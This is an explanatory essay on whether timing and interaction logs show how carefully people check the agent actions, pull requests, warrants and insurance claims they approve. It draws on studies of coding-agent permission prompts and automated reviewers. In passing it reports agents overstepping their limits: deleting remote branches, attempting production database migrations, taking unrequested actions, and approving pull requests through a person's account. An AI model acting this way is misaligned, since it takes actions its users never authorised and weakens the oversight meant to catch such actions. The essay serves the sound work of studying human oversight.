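# Decision time, dwell time and interaction telemetry as measures of how carefully reviewers check what they approve

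## What an approval record shows and what it leaves out

A computer system can record decision time, dwell time and interaction telemetry while a person reviews an item and decides whether to approve it. Decision time runs from when the item appears to when the reviewer decides. Dwell time is how long an alert, page or screen stays open or, in eye-tracking research, how long the gaze stays on one region. Interaction telemetry is the automatic log of the reviewer's on-screen actions, such as opening, scrolling, typing, moving the cursor and clicking. One use of these records is to estimate how carefully the reviewer checked the item, which nobody can observe directly.

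AI agents have given that estimate a new use. An agent is a program built on a language model that carries out a task in many steps, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can stop before a step and show a permission prompt, which the user allows or denies. The prompts exist because agents sometimes go wrong. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases from the company's incident log, including an agent that deleted remote branches of a code repository after misreading an instruction and another that attempted migrations against a production database. The person who answers the prompt is usually also the person who wants the task finished. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) describe this double role in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* as one reason why having an overseer does not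 guarantee reliable oversight.

Claude Code can export a log of these decisions to the user's organisation. According to Anthropic's documentation, each entry has a timestamp, the name of the tool, the word "accept" or "reject", and a field for the source of the decision. The source is "config" when the software decided without asking anyone, for instance because a settings rule covered the action or the user had already granted access for the rest of the session. In sessions that run outside the interactive terminal, values that begin with "user" can also appear on later actions that match an earlier choice. A count of "accept" entries therefore includes decisions that no person made on that occasion. The entry includes the text of the command only if someone has switched on an extra setting, and no field records whether the user read it. The time a prompt spent waiting for an answer appears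 only in separate traces, which are in beta and off by default, and it doesn't separate time spent reading from time away from the desk.

An "accept" that did come from a person shows that someone chose to let the action run, but not that they scrutinised it. Scrutiny here means evaluation that could have led the reviewer to reject the item had it been wrong. An engineer who glances at a familiar command for one second has scrutinised it if they would have noticed a wrong directory. A user who reads every word of a command without understanding any of it has not, because the reading could not have led them to reject it. Both leave the same log entry, since the log doesn't record what the reviewer would have done had the command been wrong. Studying scrutiny therefore requires a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one that can't be measured directly.

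The same gap appears in hiring as well as in software. Employers told the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, that humans were meaningfully involved in their hiring because managers reviewed the scores an automated system gave candidates and then chose candidates themselves. The employers could not consistently show how they kept managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO often saw managers rubber-stamp the scores of lower-scoring candidates or not intervene at all.

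Asking reviewers how carefully they check is easy, but their answers are hard to rely on. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permission requests, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim and 20.6% said they approve by default (the answers overlap). A third said they had become less careful over time, which Salerno and colleagues think is probably an underestimate because it was self-reported. Reviewers' confidence is no more reliable. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a laboratory study of 36 people working with a programming agent, participants were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

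### One dangerous command per session

A more direct method is to plant known errors in the review stream and see whether reviewers catch them. The catch rate is the share of faulty or dangerous items that reviewers reject. Planting errors lets researchers observe what a reviewer does with a faulty item instead of inferring what the reviewer would have done.

What counts as a catch still matters. *EduPanel* (2026) tested an AI system that rates teaching videos, and planted wrong ratings among its outputs. Experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct outputs. They found 55% of the errors that were off by four points and 29% of those that were off by two. Yet they seldom changed their own ratings afterwards, revising 21% where the AI was wrong and 17% where it was right. Noticing an error did not reliably lead them to act on it. At a permission prompt, noticing a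 problem protects nothing unless the reviewer refuses the request, so the catch rate there has to count refusals.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 7, 2026) reports a planted-error experiment on permission prompts. The company hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to work in a purpose-built environment, not on their own projects. The testers knew they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so approving it caused no harm.

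The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a sampling error of about two percentage points either way. Anthropic also ran the same commands through auto mode, a feature in which a separate model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. By subtraction, 110 would have got past both.

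The testers' catch rate also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% of dangerous commands blocked early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The most natural explanation is habituation, the decline in attention to a prompt as it is repeated. The standard research definition, which *Habituation to pain* traces to Thompson and Spencer and to a 2009 revision by Rankin and colleagues, covers a weakening response to a repeated stimulus but excludes fatigue of the senses or muscles. Software companies tend to write of "approval fatigue" instead, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside, because a tester fifty prompts into a session may have stopped paying attention to the prompts, be tired, or want to finish. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found a similar change over longer periods in code review. As reviewers gained experience, they approved more of the changes that AI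 agents proposed and wrote fewer inline comments.

Each tester met one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than the same people over a session. Anthropic does not report how the study chose when to make the swap or how many testers were in the late group. If people who rushed through their tasks accumulated more prompts, the late group had more hurried people from the beginning, and part of the fall reflects that difference rather than the effect of fifty prompts.

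The setting may also have biased the result, though the direction is not obvious. Testers in somebody else's sandbox have little to lose from a bad command and may approve what they would refuse on their own machines. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual. The testers' expertise is also a little unclear, because the text of the post calls them professional testers, while a chart caption described by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls them developers. The company was also assessing its own product, in a post that explains why that product should replace human approval as the default. Willison nonetheless found the result about people easy to believe, and asked for more independent confirmation only of the company's claims about prompt injection (attacks that hide instructions in content the agent reads).

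An experiment with a different design found a much higher catch rate. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action themselves blocked 59.7% of the overreaching ones. Results varied widely by action. Thirty of the 34 allowed an unrequested call to the airport, but only 7 allowed a public post announcing that the user was travelling.

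Several differences could explain the gap between 60% and 13.6%. More than a third of the actions in Yan's simulated day were bad, while the testers saw only one bad action in a whole session. Yan's simulated day was also short, the prompts described each action in plain language, and participants only had to approve actions, whereas the testers also had a coding task to finish. The bad actions also differed in kind, since $12 of unrequested travel insurance is much less serious than a dangerous command. There is probably no single human catch rate for agent actions, and 13.6% is best read as the rate for rare dangers that appear during other work. Participants in Yan's study reported high control under every permission design, including one that let more overreach through.

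### Why a 97% approval rate is ambiguous

Besides the experiment, Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts in ordinary use (an earlier Anthropic post put it at 93%). The company thinks such a high rate suggests that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone does not support that conclusion, because most requests are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

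When dangerous requests are rare, the approval rate barely depends on how many of them the reviewer catches. Let *b* be the share of requests that are dangerous, *c* the share of dangerous requests that the reviewer rejects, and *f* the share of safe requests that the reviewer rejects. The approval rate is then 1 − *bc* − (1 − *b*)*f*. Suppose two requests in a thousand are dangerous. If two reviewers reject safe requests at the same rate, but one catches every dangerous request and the other catches none, their approval rates differ by only 0.2 percentage points. Ordinary refusals of safe requests obscure a difference that small. A reviewer who refuses 3% of all requests at random has the same 97% approval rate as one who refuses every dangerous request and about 2.8% of the safe ones. The rarity of dangerous requests also limits how well any flag on suspicious approvals can work.

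An automated reviewer at OpenAI combined a very high approval rate with a high catch rate. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a second agent that decides whether Codex may act outside its sandbox, the restricted area in which it normally runs. It approved 99.1% of real requests from inside the company, a higher rate than Claude Code's human users. It also denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which the agent under review overstepped what the user wanted. Nobody could have inferred that catch rate from the approval rate alone.

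Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval before it starts work, so they do not approve everything the software shows them. The figure is consistent with the company's view that plans get more scrutiny than single commands. But users may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, or because reading it reminded them of a requirement. Without a count of the faulty plans, we cannot calculate what share of them users caught.

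The 97% approval rate means little without the results from the planted commands. After 50 or more prompts, the testers refused these dangerous commands about 5% of the time, while users in ordinary work refuse about 3% of all prompts. The two rates are close, as one would expect if reviewers were not evaluating the commands at all, though the comparison is loose because it involves different people doing different work. The prompts are also not a representative sample of what agents do. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether.

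### What a proxy has to do

Planted errors directly measure how often reviewers catch mistakes, but an organisation cannot fill its review queue with them, and they give a catch rate for a group of reviewers without showing which particular approvals involved any thought. These limits explain the interest in signals that every review produces. Time is the easiest to collect. Records of opening and scrolling show whether the relevant material was ever on the reviewer's screen. Eye trackers record gaze, which is closer to what the reviewer took in. Input records cover what the reviewer did with the keyboard and cursor, such as typing a comment or moving the pointer along a line of code.

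To be useful, a signal must meet two conditions. First, when an item is wrong, the signal must differ between reviewers who reject it and those who approve it. A signal that only rises with the item's length or difficulty, or is only higher on average for conscientious people, does not meet this condition. Second, that difference must persist once reviewers know the signal is being monitored. For example, a reviewer who learns that the system flags approvals made in under five seconds can wait six seconds before approving.

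Published results on agent approvals seldom reach even the first of these. Yan's participants spent an average of 142 seconds on their 18 prompts, or about eight seconds each, but that average does not separate the overreach they caught from the overreach they missed. Anthropic's experiment had almost everything needed to answer the question: one known danger per person, a recorded response, and more than a thousand people. But the post gives no decision times, so readers cannot tell whether the 143 testers who refused took longer than the 910 who approved.

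## How review logs record waiting, opening, scrolling and active time

We would need a decision time for each tester to learn whether those who refused a dangerous command took longer than those who approved it. A log yields a decision time only if it records both when the item appeared and when the reviewer answered, and many systems record only the answer. For example, Manji (2026) notes in *Who Approved This?* that an approval on GitHub, where developers propose changes to shared code as pull requests, consists of an account, a revision, a state and a time. The record does not include when the reviewer opened the page.

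A fuller log might hold the following events for a pull request that changes five files (the times are invented).

| Event | Time |
|---|---|
| The author submits the pull request | Monday 15:00:00 |
| The system notifies the reviewer | Monday 15:00:05 |
| The reviewer opens the page | Tuesday 11:30:00 |
| The reviewer scrolls through the first three files | Tuesday 11:30:05 to 11:30:50 |
| The reviewer switches to another tab | Tuesday 11:30:50 |
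| The reviewer returns to the third file | Tuesday 12:59:20 |
| The reviewer approves without scrolling further | Tuesday 13:00:00 |

Review latency runs from submission to decision, which is 22 hours here. Decision time runs from when the page first opens to the decision, which is 90 minutes. Active review time is the part of decision time the reviewer spent working on the item. It is 90 seconds, with 50 before the reviewer switched to another tab and 40 after they returned. The latency is 880 times the active time, and most of that latency is the reviewer's evening, night and morning. A system that kept only the first and last events would record this review as 22 hours.

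Published work uses "review time" for several of these durations. *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging* (2022) lists a "review delay" that ends at the first feedback, a "review duration" that ends when the review concludes, and GitHub's "turnaround", which starts when someone assigns a reviewer. GitHub's "time to merge" starts at the first commit, so it includes time spent writing code.

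Meta uses two measures of review time, according to *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation* (Rigby, Rogers and colleagues, 2023). TimeInReview covers both waiting and reviewing, while TimeSpent covers only the time reviewers have the change's review page in front of them. In a trial with 12,500 authors, Meta's software picked a named reviewer for changes that authors had assigned only to a team. TimeInReview fell by 11.6%, with no significant fall in TimeSpent. The changes were reviewed sooner, apparently without reviewers rushing. From latency alone, Meta could not have told whether reviewers had read faster.

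Latency matters in its own right when an agent keeps working while it waits for a person. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026), in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, propose splitting it into three lags and illustrate them with an incident that OpenAI disclosed. A monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began reviewing the flag three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Nearly all of the delay came after the person started reviewing, which a single figure of almost three hours would not have shown.

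### Longer latency and fewer comments among 400 reviewers

Researchers who work from public records usually have only latency data. *Habituation at the Gate*, from June 2026, followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Their 11,429 reviews spanned about seven months of 2025 and came from GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. The study compared each person's early reviews with their later ones.

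Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews to 36.8% in the late part. Many GitHub reviews only comment, without approving or asking for changes, so these rates are not comparable with the 97% at permission prompts. Of the reviewers, 52% approved more often in the late part, 28% approved less often and the rest did not change. The study also pooled the reviews by how much experience the reviewer had at the time. Between the first tenth and the last, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and inline comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review.

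Median latency, meanwhile, rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5. The study concludes that changes spent longer in the queue and got less active inspection. The latency figures don't support that conclusion, or the alternative that reviewers spent more than three times as long inspecting each change while finding less to comment on, because they run from the opening of the pull request to the submission of the review, with no event in between. A rise of 9.6 hours is consistent with a reviewer's active time going from two minutes to either four minutes or one. The study suggests that reviewers may have built up a backlog, put routine agent changes at the bottom of it, or received them at different times of day.

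Repeated rounds of review could also lengthen latency. Latency is measured from when the pull request opens, so the figure for a second review includes the time spent reworking the code after the first. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

Changes in how a team works can have the same effect. Bashi AI, a London startup, tightened its review rules in autumn 2026. The median time from opening a pull request to merging it into the product rose from 1.0 to 21.7 hours. Over the same weeks, the number of merges nearly tripled, the team began merging changes one at a time and reorganised its automated tests, and one week had a backlog of 174 merges. Manji, the company's technical lead, treats the longer times as context and draws no conclusion from them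 about reading.

*Habituation at the Gate* offers three explanations for the rise in approvals. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code deserved more trust. They may have deliberated as before but approved more often as the backlog grew. Or they may have stopped inspecting closely after many uneventful reviews. The study favours this last explanation but does not claim to have established a cause.

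The study has some evidence that the change was specific to agents. In the same repositories, the approval rate for agents' pull requests rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July, while the rate for human-written ones fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June. The agents' pull requests did not get smaller. But better agent code would produce the same pattern. All four agents in the study received updates during 2025, and the study did not directly measure the quality of their code. The study reports that a reviewer's accumulated experience predicted approval better than the date did, which is evidence against this explanation. But experience and date advance together for any one reviewer, and half of the 400 reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the two are hard to separate.

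The argument for habituation therefore rests mostly on the comments. Reviewers whose approval rates rose more tended to cut their comments more (a rank correlation of −0.56), and according to the study, people who had merely come to trust the agents would have kept inspecting as closely. This inference seems hasty to me, because comments mostly record what a reviewer found.

 

Reviewers have less to write about when code is better, even if they inspect it just as closely. Approvals also tend to need fewer comments than requests for changes, so some of the correlation would appear even if reviewers had inspected all the code equally closely. Planting faults in the code could distinguish between these explanations.

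### Why one average misleads

Review times are heavily skewed. If nine of ten reviews take ten minutes each and the other takes ten days, the median is ten minutes but the mean is about 24 hours, which is far from any of the actual times. *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review* (2026) therefore reports both the mean and the median time that agents' pull requests wait for a decision.

A median can also mislead when the times fall into two groups. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) found that 57.7% of merged agent pull requests merged within six minutes of creation, while merged pull requests that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. The overall median is therefore under six minutes, which hides the slower group, where review might have happened. The full distribution shows both groups. Near-instant merges may also help explain why *3100 Opinions on Code Review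 in an AI World* (2026) found a lower median time to merge for agents' pull requests than for people's in every month it covered.

Automated reviewers also add fast times to the logs. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the first AI review typically arrived between one and five minutes after a pull request opened, so a "time to first review" that includes bots may not measure how long any person took. Removing accounts labelled as bots only partly solves this, because agents can also submit reviews through a person's account. At Bashi AI, Manji's account approved 86 non-bot pull requests after the rules tightened. Claude Code sessions submitted all of these approvals, and GitHub recorded each as an ordinary approval by Manji. Manji had made some of the decisions and left others to the agent, but kept no record of which were which.

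### Idle cut-offs, other tabs and other tools

The 90 seconds of active time in the invented example are correct only if the reviewer was working whenever the page was in front. Software cannot directly observe whether someone is working, so logging systems infer it from input and stop counting active time after a long enough gap without any, called the idle cut-off.

Much of the experience with such cut-offs comes from medicine, because certified electronic health record systems must log who views or edits records. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records* (Rule, Melnick and Apathy, 2022) reviews 102 studies based on these logs. The record system Epic counts time as active only while clicks or keystrokes come less than 5 seconds apart. Its competitor Cerner allows gaps of up to 45 seconds, and also counts any minute with more than 15 keystrokes, 3 clicks or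 1,700 pixels of mouse movement. Researchers who built their own measures used cut-offs from 30 seconds to 5 minutes.

Suppose the reviewer in the example spent 40 of the first 50 seconds reading a difficult function without touching the mouse or keyboard. A 5-second cut-off would count only the other 10 seconds as active time, while a 45-second cut-off would count all 50. However, a longer cut-off can also count interruptions such as phone calls. Seventeen of the 102 studies that Rule and colleagues reviewed warned that their measures might underestimate use, for example by missing time when clinicians read a chart without clicking. Only eight of the 102 reported checking a measure against another source, such as screen recordings or clinicians' own reports.

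A rule for measuring time spent writing can fail when applied to review. *Implementation outcomes of AI documentation support in routine clinical practice* timed clinicians from when they clicked into a text editor until they did something else, but excluded any time after the last keystroke. This kept conversations with patients out of the editing time. A reviewer who approves without commenting types nothing, so the same rule would discard the whole review. Researchers still need some rule, because *Metrics for Outpatient Portal Use Based on Log File Analysis* found sessions lasting several days in raw logs. *Fine-Grained Versus Coarse-Grained Data for Estimating Time-on-Task in Learning Programming* suggests that differences in how researchers measure time may partly explain contradictory findings about students.

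Parallel tabs cause a related problem, because a page can stay open behind another for hours. *Analysing Parallel and Passive Web Browsing Behavior* (2014) found that idling during browsing sessions was very common and that different ways of calculating it typically gave different results. A browser can report which tab is in front, but a reviewer with two monitors may have the change open on one while working on the other. *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), a controlled experiment, dealt with this by recording participants' screens and subtracting their breaks from the review time.

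Reviewers also do relevant work that the review page cannot log. One of the two engineers Manji surveyed has agents read the changed lines, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings against real artifacts. This engineer once found a test that failed three times out of five on a local machine, although the automated checks had passed. Both engineers said that review mattered when they tested a change against something outside the list of changed lines. Two people are little evidence, but if they are typical, time on the review page does not include the most useful part of a reviewer's work.

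When a reviewer approves items in a batch, the timestamps don't show how long the reviewer spent on each one. One of the engineers approved eight related pull requests within ten minutes, each with a written review of 459 to 870 characters. The average of 75 seconds per pull request is not a decision time, because the engineer could have studied all eight beforehand and then submitted the approvals together, or posted eight drafts written by an agent after a quick look. Manji says it is impossible to tell from the record how closely the engineer checked them.

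### Opened, scrolled into view, visible

Exposure signals record what the screen displayed, including whether the reviewer opened a file, what share of the diff (the listing of changed lines) they scrolled into view, and how long each part stayed visible. In the invented example, the reviewer displayed only three of the five files before approving all five, so they did not read the other two on that page.

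A log of openings sets an upper limit on how many people read a document. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 people shopping for software opened the licence agreement, so at most two in 1,000 can have read it on the seller's site, regardless of attention or reading speed. Most of those who opened it read no more than a small portion.

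The share of material displayed sets an upper limit on the share read there, but no lower limit. Even if every shopper had opened the licence, the log would not have shown that any of them read it. Suppose the three files in the example held 600 lines and the screen fitted 50 at a time. A reviewer could scroll through them all in 45 seconds, with each screenful visible for under four seconds, and a coverage log would show 100% for those files. Visible time reveals that kind of skimming, but it also includes time when a reviewer leaves one screenful open during lunch.

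Even the upper limit applies only to that page and that occasion. The reviewer may have already read the file in an editor or in an earlier version of the pull request. At Bashi AI, GitHub cancelled 106 approvals because someone had changed the pull request afterwards, and in 29 of those cases the change only brought the branch up to date with the main code. One engineer said that approving again after such an update took "close to zero" effort when the diff had not changed. A file left unopened during a second approval is therefore weak evidence of neglect, and the log should link that approval to the first.

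### How well the cursor follows the eyes

Cursor position might add detail by showing which of the displayed lines a person was looking at. Most of the evidence comes from search engines. Huang, White and Buscher (2012), in *User See, User Point*, recorded the gaze and cursor of 36 people doing 32 search tasks each. The average distance between gaze and cursor varied from about 130 to about 280 pixels from person to person, and seemed to depend more on personal habit than on age or gender. The cursor trailed the gaze by 700 milliseconds on average. The two were closest when people clicked or performed some other action, further apart when they used the cursor to help them read, and furthest apart when the cursor was still.

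Latifzadeh, Gwizdka and Leiva (2025), in *A Versatile Dataset of Mouse and Eye Movements*, recorded 47 people on 2,776 pages of Google results. The mean distance between cursor and gaze was 373 pixels, about twice the mean of 178 in earlier work by Huang's group, and the median was 330. The gap was larger vertically than horizontally, which is worse for reviewing code. At 20 pixels per line, a vertical error of 330 pixels is more than 16 lines, enough to put the cursor in a different function from the one the reviewer is reading.

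Better models recover some of the lost accuracy. Huang and colleagues predicted gaze 23.5% more accurately when they added features such as cursor movement and time spent on the page. They also cite Hauger and colleagues, who predicted with 79% accuracy which paragraph a person was reading on instructional pages about the game of Go. But *Gaze and Mouse Coordination in Everyday Work* (2014), which followed people through their normal activities, found that the eyes led the mouse by less than laboratory studies had reported, and that the amount depended on what people were pointing at. A model fitted to search results may therefore not transfer to code.

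The counts and sampling rates that Huang and colleagues report imply that their participants moved the cursor for roughly a third of the recorded time. The cursor was still for the other two thirds, and its position was then the poorest guide to where they were looking. Some people leave the mouse alone while they read, so a motionless cursor over a diff could mean that the reviewer is reading closely or has left the desk.

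## Very short decision times as evidence that nothing was read

A very short decision time is easier to interpret than a long one, which, like a motionless cursor, can mean that the reviewer was reading closely or was away from the screen. Reading takes a minimum amount of time, so if nobody can read an item in less than *t* seconds, a reviewer who approves it sooner cannot have read all of it during that review.

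*How Many Words Do We Read per Minute?* (Brysbaert, 2019) combined 190 studies and put the average silent reading speed for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. At about four words a second, a 250-word description of a change takes about 62 seconds to read. A reviewer who approves it after four seconds has had time to read about 16 words, or slightly fewer, because decision time also includes moving the pointer and clicking.

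Many people read faster than average, so the estimate is not the minimum time a reviewer needs. The four-second approval is still far too fast, because reading 250 words in that time would require a speed of 3,750 words a minute, more than 15 times the average. An approval after 40 seconds would require only 375 words a minute, which some fast readers manage. The argument is therefore strong only for times far below the estimate.

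A minimum decision time based on reading speed is very low for short items. A six-word shell command takes about a second and a half to read, while participants in Yan's simulated day averaged about eight seconds per prompt. Only nearly instant approvals of such a command would fall below the minimum. A developer may also have to remember which directory the agent is in to know what a deletion command will remove, and there is no standard figure for how long that takes. The minimum therefore detects only the most extreme cases of careless approval.

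### Choosing a cut-off

The simplest rule is one fixed cut-off for every item. Al Awad, Ivanov and Tikhonova (2025) used one in *Optimizing LLM Code Suggestions*, a study of an assistant that proposes code while a developer types. They counted a rejection within 0.3 seconds as "blind", meaning the developer had not read the suggestion, because their pilot studies found that rejections this fast were consistently blind. The figure is plausible, since people need roughly 0.2 seconds just to react to something new on a screen.

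The assistant first made a suggestion after every keystroke, and 453 of 5,193 rejections (8.7%) were blind. When it waited for a fixed pause of 0.6 to 1.4 seconds, the share fell to 1.3%. When the pause adapted to how often the developer had recently accepted suggestions, the share fell to 0.36%, or 3 of 840. Only nine developers used the assistant enough to count, but the fall is large. Al Awad and colleagues attribute blind rejections to suggestions that arrive just as the developer resumes typing. Very fast responses can therefore indicate a badly timed prompt rather than a careless person.

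A cut-off of 0.3 seconds also misses many decisions made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the whole item. At four words a second, someone who rejects a 20-word suggestion after one second has read about a fifth of it, yet the rejection does not count as blind. A cut-off based on reading speed avoids this by rising with the length of the item. However, someone has to choose which speed to assume, and a speed measured on prose may not suit code, tables or legal boilerplate that the reviewer has seen many times.

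Research on educational tests offers a method that needs no assumed reading speed. Some people taking a test answer questions without reading them, perhaps because they are running out of time or do not care about the result. Researchers call this rapid guessing. Schnipke and Scrams (1997), in *Modeling Item Response Times with a Two-State Mixture Model*, treated the response times to a question as a mixture of rapid guesses and real attempts to solve it. The density of all response times is then

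*f*(*t*) = *w* · *f*₁(*t*) + (1 − *w*) · *f*₂(*t*)

where *f*₁ is the distribution of fast responses, *f*₂ is the distribution of slow ones, and *w* is the share of responses that are fast. Researchers often use log-normal distributions, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, because response times are never negative and have a long tail of slow values. Each component then has the density

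*f*ₖ(*t*) = exp(−(ln *t* − *μ*ₖ)² / 2*σ*ₖ²) / (*t* *σ*ₖ √(2π))

where *μ*ₖ is the logarithm of the component's median time and *σ*ₖ is its spread on the log scale. Software estimates *w* and the two distributions from the times alone. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a response of length *t* came from the fast component is

P(fast | *t*) = *w* · *f*₁(*t*) / [*w* · *f*₁(*t*) + (1 − *w*) · *f*₂(*t*)]

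As an invented example, suppose 60% of the answers to a permission prompt are fast, with a median of 1.5 seconds, and 40% are slow, with a median of 8 seconds. Both distributions have a spread of 0.5 on the log scale. An answer that takes two seconds then has a 98% probability of belonging to the fast distribution, and one that takes four seconds has a 36% probability. The two are equally likely at about 3.7 seconds. If only 20% of the answers were fast, that point would fall to 2.8 seconds. A cut-off from one group of reviewers may therefore be wrong for another, even if both groups read at the same speed.

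Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, used this kind of model to screen responses to a survey of developers who work with coding agents. They first set the cut-off at half the median time in their pilot, as earlier surveys had done, which gave 12 minutes. They then noticed two groups of completion times among the 379 remaining responses from people recruited through social media and referrals. A mixture of two log-normal distributions fitted these times better than a single distribution, even after a penalty for the extra parameters (the Bayesian information criterion differed by 121, where a difference above 10 usually counts as very strong evidence). The two components were equally likely at 13.2 minutes, so the team excluded responses that took less than 13 minutes.

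This removed 251 of the 379 responses, or 66%. The team had first removed the responses that failed the survey's attention checks, so all 251 had passed them. Either the checks let through many careless respondents, or the time rule removed some honest ones. Wu and colleagues point out that AI agents can pass attention checks. They also found that every response from Prolific, a paid panel, took longer than 12 minutes. Both points support the time rule. But a mixture model shows only that two overlapping curves describe the times better than one. A response that took 13.2 minutes is equally likely to belong to either curve, so any cut-off near there will misclassify some people in both directions.

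Researchers can check whether very fast answers on an educational test are guesses, because each question has a right answer. If the fast answers are correct only about as often as random answers would be, they were probably guesses. This check does not work on an approval log, because dangerous requests are so rare that a reviewer who approves everything without looking is almost always right.

### Utah judges and warrants they may have seen before

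Search warrants are a good test of the argument because they are long and a judge is supposed to read the officer's sworn statement before approving a search. Utah Public Radio's *Data* explains that Utah's electronic warrant system records when an officer submits a warrant, when the judge begins viewing it and when the judge approves it. Decision time can therefore be measured from when the judge begins viewing the warrant, excluding the time it spent waiting.

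de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025), in *Unwarranted Warrants*, analysed more than 33,000 applications from three years of this system. The median review took three minutes, and judges opened, reviewed and approved one warrant in ten within 60 seconds. They approved over 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually. The approval rates are as ambiguous as the 97% at Claude Code's permission prompts, since officers may mostly submit sound applications. The review times are more informative. After accounting for the length and complexity of the warrants, de Figueiredo and colleagues concluded that judges had not read many of them carefully, or had not read them in full.

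The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) found that a judge had spent 26 seconds on a nine-page affidavit before approving a search of a massage parlour. At 240 words a minute, the judge could have read about 100 words in that time. If each page held 250 words, reading all nine would have taken more than nine minutes. Another judge spent 34 seconds on five pages before letting officers put a GPS tracker on a car.

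Court officials told the newspaper that such times could have innocent explanations. A judge who had already read a warrant and refused it would need little time to check the corrections. An officer working on a large investigation might also submit several warrants that repeat the same facts. In both cases the judge already knows some of the material, so the minimum reading time should be based only on what is new.

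The figures from de Figueiredo and colleagues roughly limit how many of the very short decision times resubmission can explain. If judges approved 93% of applications at the first attempt and 98% in the end, only about 5% were approved after an earlier refusal. One in ten warrants took a minute or less, so resubmissions would make up only about half of these even if all of them were decided that quickly.

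The approval rates do not limit the shared-facts explanation in the same way. A judge could read the first of five related affidavits in full and then look only for the differences in the other four. This would be careful work, and the log would show one long review and four short ones. The text of the affidavits could reveal whether this happened, because software can measure how much of each one repeats an earlier one that the same judge had opened.

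The differences still need attention, though. De Figueiredo and colleagues give the example of Breonna Taylor, whom police shot dead in Louisville in 2020 after breaking down her door. According to press reports they cite, the judge had signed five no-knock warrants within 12 minutes. A no-knock warrant requires evidence of danger or of likely destruction of evidence. The affidavit for Taylor's home had little or no such evidence about her or her boyfriend, and familiarity with the rest of the investigation would not have supplied it.

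The Utah judiciary rejects the study's conclusions, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). The judiciary says it pointed out inaccuracies in the data almost a year before publication and that the researchers chose not to make its suggested corrections. Its own data show an average of about 12 minutes per warrant. If the study's timestamps are wrong, its conclusions could be wrong too, but the judiciary's statement does not identify the errors.

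The 12-minute mean can still be consistent with the study's median of three, because a few very long reviews can raise the mean that far. Utah's earlier figures had a similar gap. In the year from April 2017, judges spent a mean of about eight minutes per warrant, but less than three on more than half of them. The number of long affidavits that judges approved in seconds matters more to the argument from reading time than either average.

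De Figueiredo and colleagues also read a random sample of warrants and found cases in which review had clearly failed. Unlike the timestamps, these cases are direct evidence of errors. Comparing how often review failed among fast and slow approvals would connect the two kinds of evidence. Fast review predates the electronic system. De Figueiredo and colleagues cite a 1985 study by Van Duizend and others, who observed 84 warrant proceedings and found a median time of two minutes and 12 seconds.

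### Cigna and work done before the reviewer sees the item

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied through a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis, according to internal documents described in a March 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. They denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022. The system checked whether the diagnosis in a claim was on Cigna's list of accepted diagnoses for the procedure. If it was not, the claim went to a company doctor for denial, because many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer can refuse it on medical grounds. The doctors were approving refusals, so scrutiny would have meant an evaluation that could lead them to pay the claim instead.

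At four words a second, 1.2 seconds is enough time to read about five words. Cigna doctors signed denials in batches, and one former Cigna doctor said that 50 took ten seconds. A doctor could, in principle, have studied a list before signing it.

The number of denials also limits how long each review could have taken, without relying on the 1.2-second figure. A company spreadsheet listed 121,000 PxDx denials by one doctor in the first two months of 2022. If that doctor had worked on nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, each claim would have received less than ten seconds, including any time spent studying it beforehand. Ten seconds might be enough to compare two codes with a familiar policy, but not to read a patient's records.

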